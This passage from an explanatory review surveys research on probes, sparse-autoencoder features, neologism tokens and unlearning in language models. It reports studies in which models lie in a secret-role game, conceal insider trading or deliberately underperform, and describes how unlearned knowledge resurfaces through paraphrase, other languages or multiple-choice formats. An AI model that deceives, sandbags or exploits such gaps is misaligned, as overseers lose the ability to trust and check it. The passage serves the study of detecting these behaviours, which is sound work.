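Tsatsos next used OR-Bench, which other researchers had written by a different method. The probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier, and in one model the advantage was only 0.03. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged:

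- 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts
- 29 to 42 per cent of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign
- 0 to 3 per cent of ordinary instructions from another collection

XSTest's pairs broke the link between harm and certain words, but OR-Bench's benign prompts sound harmful in other ways. Paired training can only remove the shortcuts that its pairs cover. The exact error rates also depend on OR-Bench's labels, which come from a moderation procedure and may be debatable in borderline cases.

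A cut-off chosen on one collection of prompts can miss most of the harmful prompts in another. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes transferred well from one model to its descendants. When Tsatsos applied them without retraining to eight models that developers had made by further training the original four, the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The bank might therefore be able to keep its probe after a model update, but it should check the cut-off on its own emails.

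#### Asking the model to classify first

Researchers can also improve a probe by changing what the model is doing when they read its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to begin its reply by classifying the input. They read the activation at the end of the instruction and then discarded the instruction, so the model's answer to the user stayed the same. To test generalisation, they left out one collection of prompts at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and tested it on the collection they had left out.

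With the classes named "malicious" and "benign", the instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points in a Llama model, 3.2 in a Gemma model and 0.6 in a Qwen model whose AUC was already close to the maximum. Replacing those names with "A" and "B" made little difference, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. In the Llama model, neither an irrelevant fact about the ocean nor a request to read carefully raised the AUC.

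The probe's success in ranking prompts therefore came mostly from the request to classify, and the everyday name added little. The real names did help when the cut-off allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness, because their instruction is the kind of pattern that Wang and colleagues warned about.

### Tracing a probe's score back to words

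The tests described so far compare a probe's inputs and outputs. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied how the model produces the pattern a probe reads. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 2 2B with a *transcoder*, a network that does nearly the same computation using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They could then trace which features raised the probe's score on a given text.

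For toxicity, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity and was present in about half of the prompts. The other responds to strong swear words and slurs. The researchers had used paired texts meant to separate intent from keywords, but these two features still predicted much of the probe's score.

The other probes also relied on features that you wouldn't expect from the probes' names. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active for praise and criticism, so it probably marks the text as a review. The "reasoning" probe used a feature that responds to choices such as "formal or casual". The falsehood probe used one that responds to place names, and its training data included false statements like "The capital of France is Berlin".

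A probe that relies on early word features may still detect the concept. Any detector of insults has to start from words, and later layers may distinguish text that endorses an insult from text that reports one. The evidence against the toxicity probe is that the early features accounted for so much of its score. Testing it on quoted insults and polite threats would show how much the later layers add.

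Palit and colleagues also removed features and measured how the probe's score and the model's next word changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and lowered the average score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features that contributed only to the probe changed the next word in a quarter of cases.

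The experiment shows that a probe can read something that has little to do with the model's next word. It doesn't rule out an effect later in the reply.

### Features chosen by their label

Sparse autoencoders, which AxBench also tested, offer a way to look for concepts without choosing training texts for each one. Such a network learns to rebuild activations from a long list of features:

rebuilt activation = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + constant

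Training rewards the network for rebuilding each activation accurately while leaving most feature strengths at zero, so each activation uses only a few features. In *automatic labelling*, a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "deception and betrayal". Someone who wants to detect deception can then search the descriptions for "deception".

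A feature is labelled only after it has been found, but the label can still mislead. The label describes the examples that activate the feature most strongly, which may all come from one kind of text. A feature that responds to articles about fraud could be labelled "deception" and stay inactive when the model itself lies.

#### Features labelled "deception" during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a party game. The prompt gives the model a secret role as leader of the hidden side and tells it to play to win. The other players then demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer will probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

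In a game with secret roles, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies examined in a Gemma model. Only one of the expected features, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. That feature might respond to the secret roles whether or not the model lies, which could be tested by checking whether it is also active during honest answers in the same game.

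DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than a hundred deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. In one version of the game the sides were Snails and Slugs, and the model kept saying "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning the features down to their minimum didn't stop this behaviour. A label did work for a topic, since turning down a feature labelled "bananas" with the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

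Bad labels are only one possible explanation. The features may represent deception as a topic, much as Gangloff's concept vectors for mathematics measured what a text was about. A model may also represent lying in a game it has been told to win differently from other deception. Or the lie may depend on many features at once, so adjusting one at a time isn't enough. The samples were small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

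They had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared feature activity between the cases where it made the trade and those where it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". The clusters may therefore reflect differences in how the prompts described the trade, and aren't yet evidence of a general signal for dishonesty.

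#### Why a correctly labelled feature can have gaps

Even when a feature's label is generally accurate, the feature may not activate on every word that fits it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is never in doubt. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell it correctly.

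The cause is the reward for using few features. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for the word "short". The autoencoder can rebuild the activation for "short" with two features:

1 × s + 1 × h

or with a single feature whose direction already contains both:

1 × (s + h)

Using the "short" feature alone gives the same result as using it with the "starts with S" feature, but incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The "short" feature therefore comes to encode the first letter as well, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. They produced it in a toy model by making one feature occur only when another did, and it disappeared when the features were independent.

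They confirmed the explanation in Gemma. Turning off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part of that feature along the "starts with S" direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the number of features or how many were active didn't solve the problem.

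The same thing could happen to any broad concept with common special cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption in general terms. It occurs when

μ(narrow concept ∩ broad feature inactive) > 0

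where μ measures how much of the data falls into the overlap. If 100 of the bank's 1,000 emails are about kickbacks and the "bribery" feature is inactive on 60 of them, the overlap is 0.06. The definition counts even a tiny overlap, so a useful report gives the size of the gap and says which cases fall into it.

A concept can also be divided among several features, with no single feature for the whole concept. *Tree SAE* describes separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This problem, called *feature splitting*, gets worse in larger autoencoders, but it is easier to repair because researchers can find the separate features and combine them. Chanin and colleagues detect it by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L, accuracy jumped when they added a second feature, because one feature covered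 uppercase and the other lowercase.

Labelled features may also be too fine or too superficial to capture an abstract concept. In a small pilot on Gemma 3 1B, Nayan and colleagues compared autoencoder features with their probe for evaluation. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, and most of the features that differed strongly between evaluation and deployment were about formatting.

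#### Descriptions that improved a probe

Written descriptions can still help when researchers use them to choose among directions and then test the result. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. The probe transferred poorly to other tasks, with an AUC of 0.71 on one where a model conceals insider trading and 0.61 on one where a model deliberately underperforms.

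Yoo and Skapars then found the 100 main directions of variation in the training activations. A language model described each direction from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and rated how likely the direction was to matter outside role-playing. They kept the 19 directions with the highest rating and retrained the probe on those alone. The probe's AUC rose to 0.88 for insider trading and 0.66 for underperformance.

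For comparison, they also used labelled examples from the new tasks to help choose directions, which gave 0.93 and 0.83. Without any such examples, the descriptions had closed 78 per cent of the gap in one task and 25 per cent in the other. Choosing the 19 directions with the most variation did much worse on both tasks.

Yoo and Skapars used one model and one source of training data, and they didn't check whether the model uses the chosen directions. But their result suggests that the directions an ordinary probe relies on most can be superficial, and that a description in words can help find better ones.

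The bank's engineer can likewise use labels to draw up a shortlist of features. A feature labelled "bribery" should go through the same tests as a probe. It also needs a separate score for each kind of bribery, since an average can hide a complete failure on kickbacks. If the feature misses some kinds, the engineer can combine it with others or go back to a probe. In the first-letter experiments, no single feature performed as well as a linear probe trained on the same activations.

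## Training a new token on examples and comparing it with ordinary words

The bank's engineer could also start from the behaviour instead of the word "bribery". The engineer would collect replies in which a model turns down a disguised bribe, then train a new token that makes the model reply that way. The engineer could then replace the token with ordinary words to see which have the same effect.

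In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models divide up the world differently, and that using a familiar label like "sentiment" makes researchers more likely to assume that a model's concept matches their own. They propose using a new word, or *neologism*, which doesn't carry that assumption. Researchers add a new token to the model and train its embedding on examples of a behaviour, while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

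### How neologism learning works

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For each behaviour, they did the following:

1. They took 700 questions and had a stronger model answer each one three times in the desired way, for example in a single sentence. These are the *chosen* answers. The *rejected* answers show Gemma's usual behaviour.
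2. They added one row to Gemma's embedding table, starting from the embedding of a neutral word ("accurate" or "single").
3. They added a request for a certain kind of answer to every question, with the new token as the adjective.
4. They adjusted the numbers in the new row to make the chosen answers more likely, and left everything else in the model unchanged.

Gemma processes only the token's embedding, so the token's name has no effect. When the token is absent, the model behaves exactly as before.

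The loss compares the model with its state before training. Let C be the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer, and R the change for the rejected one. Then

loss = −log σ(β(C − R)) − log σ(βC)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scale. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. It could also fall if both answers became less likely and the rejected one dropped further, so the second term rewards a rise in the chosen answer itself. At the start, C and R are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. With β at 0.2, raising C to 2 and lowering R to −1 brings it down to 0.95.

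Everyday language still plays a part, because the stronger model wrote the chosen answers in response to plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." Gemma is never given these instructions, but they determine what the examples look like. A token for "flattery" therefore reflects what the stronger model writes when asked to flatter.

### The plug-in test

Gemma can answer questions about its new token, for example by listing synonyms. Such a self-description may be invented, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with a *plug-in test*. They put the description in the token's place and measure how far the behaviour moves from Gemma's usual level towards that of the training examples:

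share of the target = (score − usual score) ÷ (training score − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence token averaged 1.2, a difference of 41.7. One of the synonyms Gemma gave for this token was "statement". Asking for "a statement answer" cut the length to 7.0 sentences, a drop of 35.9, or 86 per cent of that difference.

Hewitt and colleagues tested single synonyms and a longer description. To get the description, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the token and supplied the first words of each reply so that it would answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, then condensed the replies into one instruction. The table shows the share of the target that each input reached on 100 new questions.

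| Target behaviour | New token | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
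| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

A figure above 100 per cent means that the model went further than the training examples. The token clearly controls most of these behaviours. The synonyms do much worse, and much of their average comes from "statement". Without the one-sentence row, the first synonym reaches only 15 per cent. The last column also somewhat overstates how well synonyms work, because it reports whichever one happened to score highest.

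Many of the synonyms are close in meaning to the word the token started from. The token for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and Gemma gave it the synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The token for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma gave it "exact" and "precise". Low scores for such words don't mean English has no good word for the behaviour. "Flattering" is an obvious candidate for the flattery token, but it wasn't among the words tested.

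The 83 per cent for long descriptions should also be treated with caution, because Gemma's replies often displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. In one reply, Gemma described the flattery token as a robotic, overly formal way of speaking, but in others it praised the questioner's brilliance. Gemini's summary asked for warm compliments and scored 100 per cent, but Gemini could have inferred that instruction from the praise alone. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

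A description can also pass the test while producing a different behaviour from the token's. The token for wrong answers was trained on answers that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. Its long description, an instruction to produce random words or strings of characters, scored higher than the token itself. A random string is an incorrect answer, but it doesn't resemble a plausible mistake. Researchers should compare outputs on several measures, such as length, fluency and correctness, before claiming that two inputs are equivalent.

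### The case of "lack"

The plug-in test grew out of an informal experiment. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms for a token trained on one-sentence answers. Gemma's output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave a list beginning with "no", "lack" and "absence". Hewitt recalls in a blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that the team first thought this was a negative result.

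Hewitt and colleagues then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new token, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, an ordinary word that a model treats as equivalent to a neologism though people would not.

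The effect may extend beyond Google's models. Paper Notes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, an unofficial summary of the later conference version, reports that GPT-5's responses fell from 29 to 5.5 sentences. GPT-5 also sometimes mentioned "laconic", according to the summary, so it may have read "lack" as a misspelling of that word. Hewitt and colleagues note that "lack" shares no tokens with "laconic", but a model can recognise a misspelling that splits into different tokens.

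The case is good evidence that a word can affect a model in a way people wouldn't predict. Someone checking whether a model can still be made to answer briefly would be unlikely to try "lack". But the results don't justify calling "lack" a synonym. It shortened answers to 15.8 sentences, 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training examples, whereas "statement", which makes some sense to a human reader, went 86 per cent of the way.

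The experiment also needs a control with unrelated words, because an odd request might shorten answers whichever adjective it uses. In the test of short answers, the new token had started from the word "accurate". Asking for an "accurate" answer covered 27 per cent of the distance, and asking for an "identical" answer covered 57 per cent. Not every word has this effect, since "record" left the number of sentences unchanged. Testing a few hundred random words would show how unusual "lack" is.

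The obvious comparison is with a plain request for one sentence. Hewitt writes in the blog post that Gemma's response to such a request doesn't have the terse tone that the word "lack" and the token produce, but gives no figures. The experiment measured length, and a plain request may well do better on that measure.

### When the plain name does as well

The main experiment didn't test plain names for any of its seven behaviours, so the gap between 92 and 39 per cent is between the token and Gemma's own synonyms, not the words a person would choose.

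The experiment closest to a plain-name test uses five concepts from AxBench, the steering benchmark discussed earlier. The chosen answers came from Gemma itself, prompted with a short description such as "references to islands and geographical locations". On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, those answers averaged 1.82 and the tokens' answers 1.79. Ordinary words did about as well as the tokens, but the tokens were trained to imitate the answers those words produced, so they were unlikely to score much higher.

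Park, Ramamurthi and Terry made a more direct comparison in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025). They trained new tokens in Mistral 7B to elicit short answers and answers suited to schoolchildren. They then compared the tokens with the plain instructions used to generate the training answers, and with *fine-tuning*, which trains the model itself further.

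| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New token | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |

The instruction matched the token on short answers and clearly beat it on answers for children. The results probably understate how well fine-tuning works. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which inflated the average. Measured by the median, it covered 86.9 per cent of the distance. Park and colleagues also used the same training settings for both methods and didn't look for better ones for fine-tuning. The token does have the advantage of needing only 4,096 trained numbers, against 3.4 million for fine-tuning.

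Their tokens started from "general", and the synonyms were more sensible than Gemma's. The model gave "brief" and "succinct" for the short-answer token, and "childlike" and "simple" for the other. A self-description can therefore reflect the training examples and not just the starting word.

A plain name can also fail badly. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, studied *recasting*, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. They trained a token for Llama 3.1 8B on eight definitions of recasting, with the token in place of the word. They then had the model respond to 215 sentences by Uruguayan schoolchildren that contained errors and 91 that did not.

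| Instruction | Recasts, sentences with errors | Any correction, sentences without errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 8% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| New token | 62% | 54% |
| All eight definitions in the prompt | 94% | 90% |

Asking for "recasting" by name produced fewer recasts than giving no instruction, because the model usually corrected the mistake explicitly instead. When the prompt contained the definitions, the model recast almost every time, so it was able to recast even though the name didn't prompt it to. With the definitions, however, it also "corrected" nearly all the sentences that had no mistakes.

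The same method gave no such advantage for "hallucinations", the usual term for made-up answers. Telling the model not to generate hallucinations reduced them from 28.7 to 19.1 per cent of its answers to factual questions, and the trained token reduced them to 21.9 per cent. Both reductions came mainly from the model declining to answer more often, and it was no more accurate when it did answer.

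Plain English works less well for setting length limits than for asking for short answers. In the position paper that introduced neologisms, Hewitt and colleagues asked an earlier Gemma model to "ensure" that its answers met a length limit, such as 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, it never did. When they replaced "ensure" with a trained token, many more answers met the limits. An engineer should therefore try the concept's everyday name first, then a full description, and train a token only if neither works.

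### A behaviour with no everyday name

Neologisms should be most useful for behaviours that people have no word for. Hewitt and colleagues tested one such behaviour, giving answers that a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. They trained a token for it alongside two others, one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. The token for higher-probability answers produced them in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for a prompt with five examples.

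The token for short answers, however, produced it in 72 per cent of cases. The unnamed concept may therefore have been mostly brevity, and a plain request for a short answer might have worked too. But brevity can't be all of it, because adding the unnamed token to the one for numbers raised the share of high-probability answers from 10 to 24 per cent, while the share of short answers stayed at about 4 per cent. A token can thus pick up a familiar concept that accompanies its target, much as a probe can pick up the layout of a benchmark question.

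### Finding a concept or building a new handle

Even a token that works perfectly may not correspond to anything that was already in the model. Training might instead have created an input that produces the behaviour through a process the model doesn't otherwise use. Freezing the model limits this possibility, because the token can only trigger computations that the existing weights can perform. But a trained embedding can take values that no ordinary word has, and so can combine those computations in new ways.

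A single embedding can hold a lot of new information. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained single input vectors that made a frozen Llama 3.1 8B reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. For words drawn at random from a list, the limit was 792 tokens. The model can't have had a concept of a particular random sequence beforehand, so the training must have put the information into the vector. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) reports that vectors trained on the same text from different random starts often ended up far apart. Many different vectors can produce the same text, so finding one doesn't identify a unique concept.

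Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a long invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. With the first token, the model could answer questions about the tower's architect and location. With the second, it treated the subject as a famous tower in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights. If training had stored each article in the embedding, the model should have answered factual questions well with both tokens. With the Eiffel Tower token, it was therefore probably using knowledge it already had. The test used only ten prompts per tower, and the researchers judged the answers informally.

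Further controls would make the distinction sharper for a behaviour:

- **Train a token on an arbitrary rule**, such as mentioning a colour only when the question has an even number of words. If the model learns this as easily as flattery, easy learning is no evidence that a concept of flattery was there before.
- **Start from several different words.** The embeddings may differ, but tokens that reach the same existing concept should produce similar activations in later layers.
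- **Use the token in ways that the training never covered.** A token that works like a word should combine with "not" and with other words.
- **Remove the plain-language route.** Build a steering vector from ordinary requests for the behaviour, then project it out while the model processes the token. If the token stops working, it probably relies on the same part of the model as the ordinary requests.

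For the third control, Hewitt and colleagues tested five tokens, trained with a single sentence pattern, in other patterns. The tokens reached 75 per cent of the target on average across several phrasings, and 52 per cent when a prompt combined two tokens. When the request contained "not", only 24 per cent of the behaviour remained. Unfamiliar phrasing alone can't explain such a large drop, so the tokens behave somewhat like words. Training on more phrasings made them more reliable, but that training included negated requests, so negation was no longer a new use for them.

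Training could also make the embeddings unusually long, which would fit the idea of an artificial handle. But adding a penalty for length didn't weaken the tokens, so unusual length is not what makes them work. When training used varied phrasings, the average score on the original request rose from 94 to 106 per cent with the penalty.

These tests all measure behaviour. Sastre and Rosá leave the effect of their tokens on activations to future work, and the second and fourth controls would apply there. An engineer who only wants to control a model may not care how the token works, but the mechanism matters to anyone who treats a successful token as proof that a concept exists, including researchers who use learned tokens to look for erased concepts in image generators.

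### Giving a steering vector a new name

A neologism can also help check whether a steering vector's label matches what the vector has captured. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes difference-of-means vectors for traits such as "evil". A researcher can steer a model with such a vector, train a neologism on the steered answers and ask the model what the new token means.

An informal forum study tried this in 2026 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering with the "evil" vector produced answers that an AI judge gave an average evil score of 93 out of 100. But when the model described the token trained on those answers, it mostly described existential dread, with only a hint of evil. It gave the expected description for a token trained on the original examples of evil answers.

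A self-description may be wrong, so the study tested it separately by prompting the model to be dreadful but not evil. The answers scored about as high along the "evil" vector as the steered ones, but the judge gave them an evil score of only 19. A monitor based on this vector would therefore flag gloomy but harmless text. The vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, had a similar but less severe problem with warmth.

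"Dread" isn't clearly the right name either. Answers that were evil but not dreadful scored only slightly lower along the vector, and the token described as dread still produced answers with an evil score of 80. The vector seems to respond to both evil and dread, possibly because a model told to be evil may have written the original examples like a theatrical villain. The self-description was still useful because it suggested a related concept that nobody had thought to test.

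## Unlearning by keyword and asking again in other words

An engineer can stop using a steering vector labelled "evil" if it turns out to respond to dread. Unlearning is harder to reverse, because it changes the model's weights and other people may rely on the knowledge being gone. The Harry Potter model is the clearest case to study, because Eldan and Russinovich described how they chose their label words and published the retrained model. Other researchers soon tested it with kinds of questions the two hadn't tried.

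### How the Harry Potter method works

Eldan and Russinovich explain why it works badly to simply penalise the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the Harry Potter books. Most words in a novel have little to do with its story. If a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". And a model that learns not to continue "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron" will switch to "Hermione".

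They decided instead to give the model something else to predict. For every position in the books, they wanted the word that a model would choose if it had never read them. They estimated these words as follows:

1. GPT-4 read random passages and listed expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic replacement. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The final list had about 1,500 of these *anchor terms*.
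2. They replaced the anchor terms in a block of text and ran the original Llama 2 on the result, which gave a score for every possible next token.
3. They trained a second copy of Llama 2 further on the books and ran this *reinforced model* on the unaltered text. Any token that it favoured more strongly probably came from the books, so they lowered that token's score.
4. The token with the highest remaining score became the label for that position.
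5. They trained the original model to predict these labels from the unaltered text.

Steps 2 and 3 combine into one formula:

generic score = score on rewritten text − 5 × max(0, reinforced score − score on rewritten text)

Step 3 helps where there is no anchor term to replace. Suppose that after the phrase "The scar on his", Llama 2 gives "forehead" a score of 6 and "cheek" a score of 5, while the reinforced model gives them 9 and 4. The generic score for "forehead" is 6 − 5 × 3 = −9, and "cheek" keeps its 5, so the label is "cheek".

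When the anchor term "Harry Potter" in "Harry Potter studies" is replaced with an ordinary name, Llama 2 continues the phrase with something like "art" or "the sciences". The model then learns to continue the original phrase in the same way. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" fell from 22 per cent to zero, and that of "the" rose from 9 to 57 per cent.

Because the input keeps the real name, the model can still read and write "Harry Potter". The training is meant to cut the link between the name and magic. But in the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", a simple replacement would teach the model that Harry introduces himself as Jon. To avoid this, Eldan and Russinovich left an anchor term out of the training if it had already appeared in the same block of text.

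They measured the result with 300 prompts meant to elicit information about the books. A "familiarity" score based on GPT-4's ratings of the answers fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Without the anchor terms, the method had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. With the anchor terms alone, and no reinforced model, it could reach the same familiarity score, but benchmark accuracy fell further.

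Eldan and Russinovich also found that the retrained model hadn't forgotten everything. When asked for famous fictional schools, it still listed Hogwarts, but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by another writer. They suspected that their training texts had missed parts of the Harry Potter world outside the books, such as merchandise and the theme park. They also warned that the books' many distinctive names may have made the task easier. A concept like deception has no distinctive names comparable to "Quidditch" to put on a list. They were also uncertain whether the method could remove the ideas in a work of non-fiction.

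### Other questions for the same model

Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score unfairly favored the method, because a model scores highly by writing terms from the books, which the training discourages. They therefore had GPT-4 write trivia questions about the books. The retrained model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and almost as well on questions with two options.

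Since English questions were enough to bring out the knowledge, the list's lack of Russian names can't fully explain the replies in Russian. Lynch and colleagues also trained probes on the two models' activations, and for easy questions the probes recovered the right answer equally well from both.

The evidence on other languages is more mixed than the Russian replies suggest. Schwarzschild and colleagues give three examples, and two of the questions give away part of the answer by mentioning the Harry Potter books. Lynch and colleagues found that translating the prompts sharply lowered familiarity for both the original model and the unlearned one. They took the remaining gap between the two as a sign that the forgetting had carried over to a meaningful extent, but noted that the original model's poor Spanish and Russian made it hard to tell. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe this as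 the same observation as their own, which isn't quite accurate.

Schwarzschild and colleagues have stronger evidence from probabilities. After the retraining, right answers about Harry Potter were less likely than before but still clearly more likely than wrong ones. Prompts found by an automatic search drew out 57 per cent of a set of Harry Potter responses from the original model and 50 per cent from the retrained one.

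*The Boy Who Survived* (Shostack, 2024) reports an informal test with ten prompts. Two answers named Harry Potter, and others came close. One mentioned "the harry harris series by jasper fforde", and another attributed the phrase "he who shall not be named" to a video game character called Voldemar Grunther. When asked about the word "muggle", the model still correctly explained that it means a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books, but named Terry Pratchett as their author instead of J. K. Rowling.

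Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and one of the test phrases was wrong, since the books call Harry "the boy who lived". But near misses like these are useful to look for, because a search for "Harry Potter" or "Voldemort" would count them as successful forgetting, although a reader would easily recognise the source.

Lynch and colleagues found that the retraining also made the model less familiar with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films. The films are arguably part of the target, but English mythology is not. The method therefore missed some of its target and also affected knowledge outside it, as one might expect if it follows vocabulary that the books share with older stories.

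### Later tests of languages and phrasing

Research on newer models has not settled how far unlearning in one language carries over to others. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly affected the language used for training, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting often transferred, at least in part, and that training on several languages at once gave better and more even results in the languages left out of training. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes the transfer found in earlier work as incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

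Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer depends on how closely related the languages are, whether they share a script and how common each was in the model's original training data. It also reports that a steering vector built from the change in activations caused by unlearning restored knowledge in several languages. This suggests that unlearning had added a shared signal that suppressed the answers and had left much of the knowledge in place.

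Passing a test in English is therefore weak evidence about other languages. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) took facts that a model could no longer produce in one language and looked for them in languages left out of the unlearning. Some of the facts persisted in other languages, whichever of eight languages the researchers started from. The persistence score, which is zero when no facts survive, was lowest for English, at 0.05, and reached 0.20 for Bengali.

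Rewording a question in the same language can also bring back an answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) had language models paraphrase each test question several times, and some paraphrases produced a correct answer when the original wording had not. The paper also warns about yes-or-no questions, such as whether an author's books exist in other languages. A model can often guess the answer to these, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has retained the information.

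A reworded question may also have been easier for the model before unlearning. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared nine kinds of rewording by checking which version of a question led the model to give the right answer a higher probability. After unlearning, versions with a modal verb such as "can" or "might" won 68 per cent of these comparisons, more than any other kind. But they had won 78 per cent before unlearning, and only 28 questions had such a version. Changing the sentence type is better evidence of a gap in the unlearning, because its share of wins rose from 54 to 58 per cent. Anyone who tests paraphrases should therefore run them on the original model too.

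### One fact in four formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured the effect of question format systematically. Their benchmark covers 200 well-known people, and for each one it asks about the same facts in different ways. If the target is the writer Stephen King, the model may have to:

- answer a direct question, such as "When was Stephen King born?"
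- fill in a blank in a sentence about King
- choose the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question
- answer a direct question one character at a time

The multiple-choice questions use the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the character-by-character questions use the same facts as the direct questions, so any difference in results within a pair must come from the format.

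Ye and colleagues tested four common methods. Two train the model on ordinary text. *Gradient ascent* makes texts about the person less likely, and *negative preference optimisation* does the same with a limit that keeps training stable. The other two train the model on questions and answers. *Refusal training* teaches it to answer questions about the person with something like "I don't know", and *direct preference optimisation* teaches it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer.

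The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer to a test question fell after unlearning, relative to its value before. The figures are for Llama 3 8B and are averaged over the first 100 people, each unlearned separately.

| | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before unlearning | 46% | 77% | 71% | 42% |
| Fall after gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
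| Fall after negative preference optimisation | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Fall after refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Fall after direct preference optimisation | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

Refusal training worked best on the question format used in training and had almost no effect on multiple choice. Gradient ascent worked equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, but less than half as well on multiple choice, where the answer was a letter. Ye and colleagues call this dependence on the wording of the training examples *form-dependent bias*. The bias also appeared in Mistral 7B, where gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right answer by 42 per cent on direct questions but only 3 per cent on multiple choice.

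#### Why a single letter is a good test

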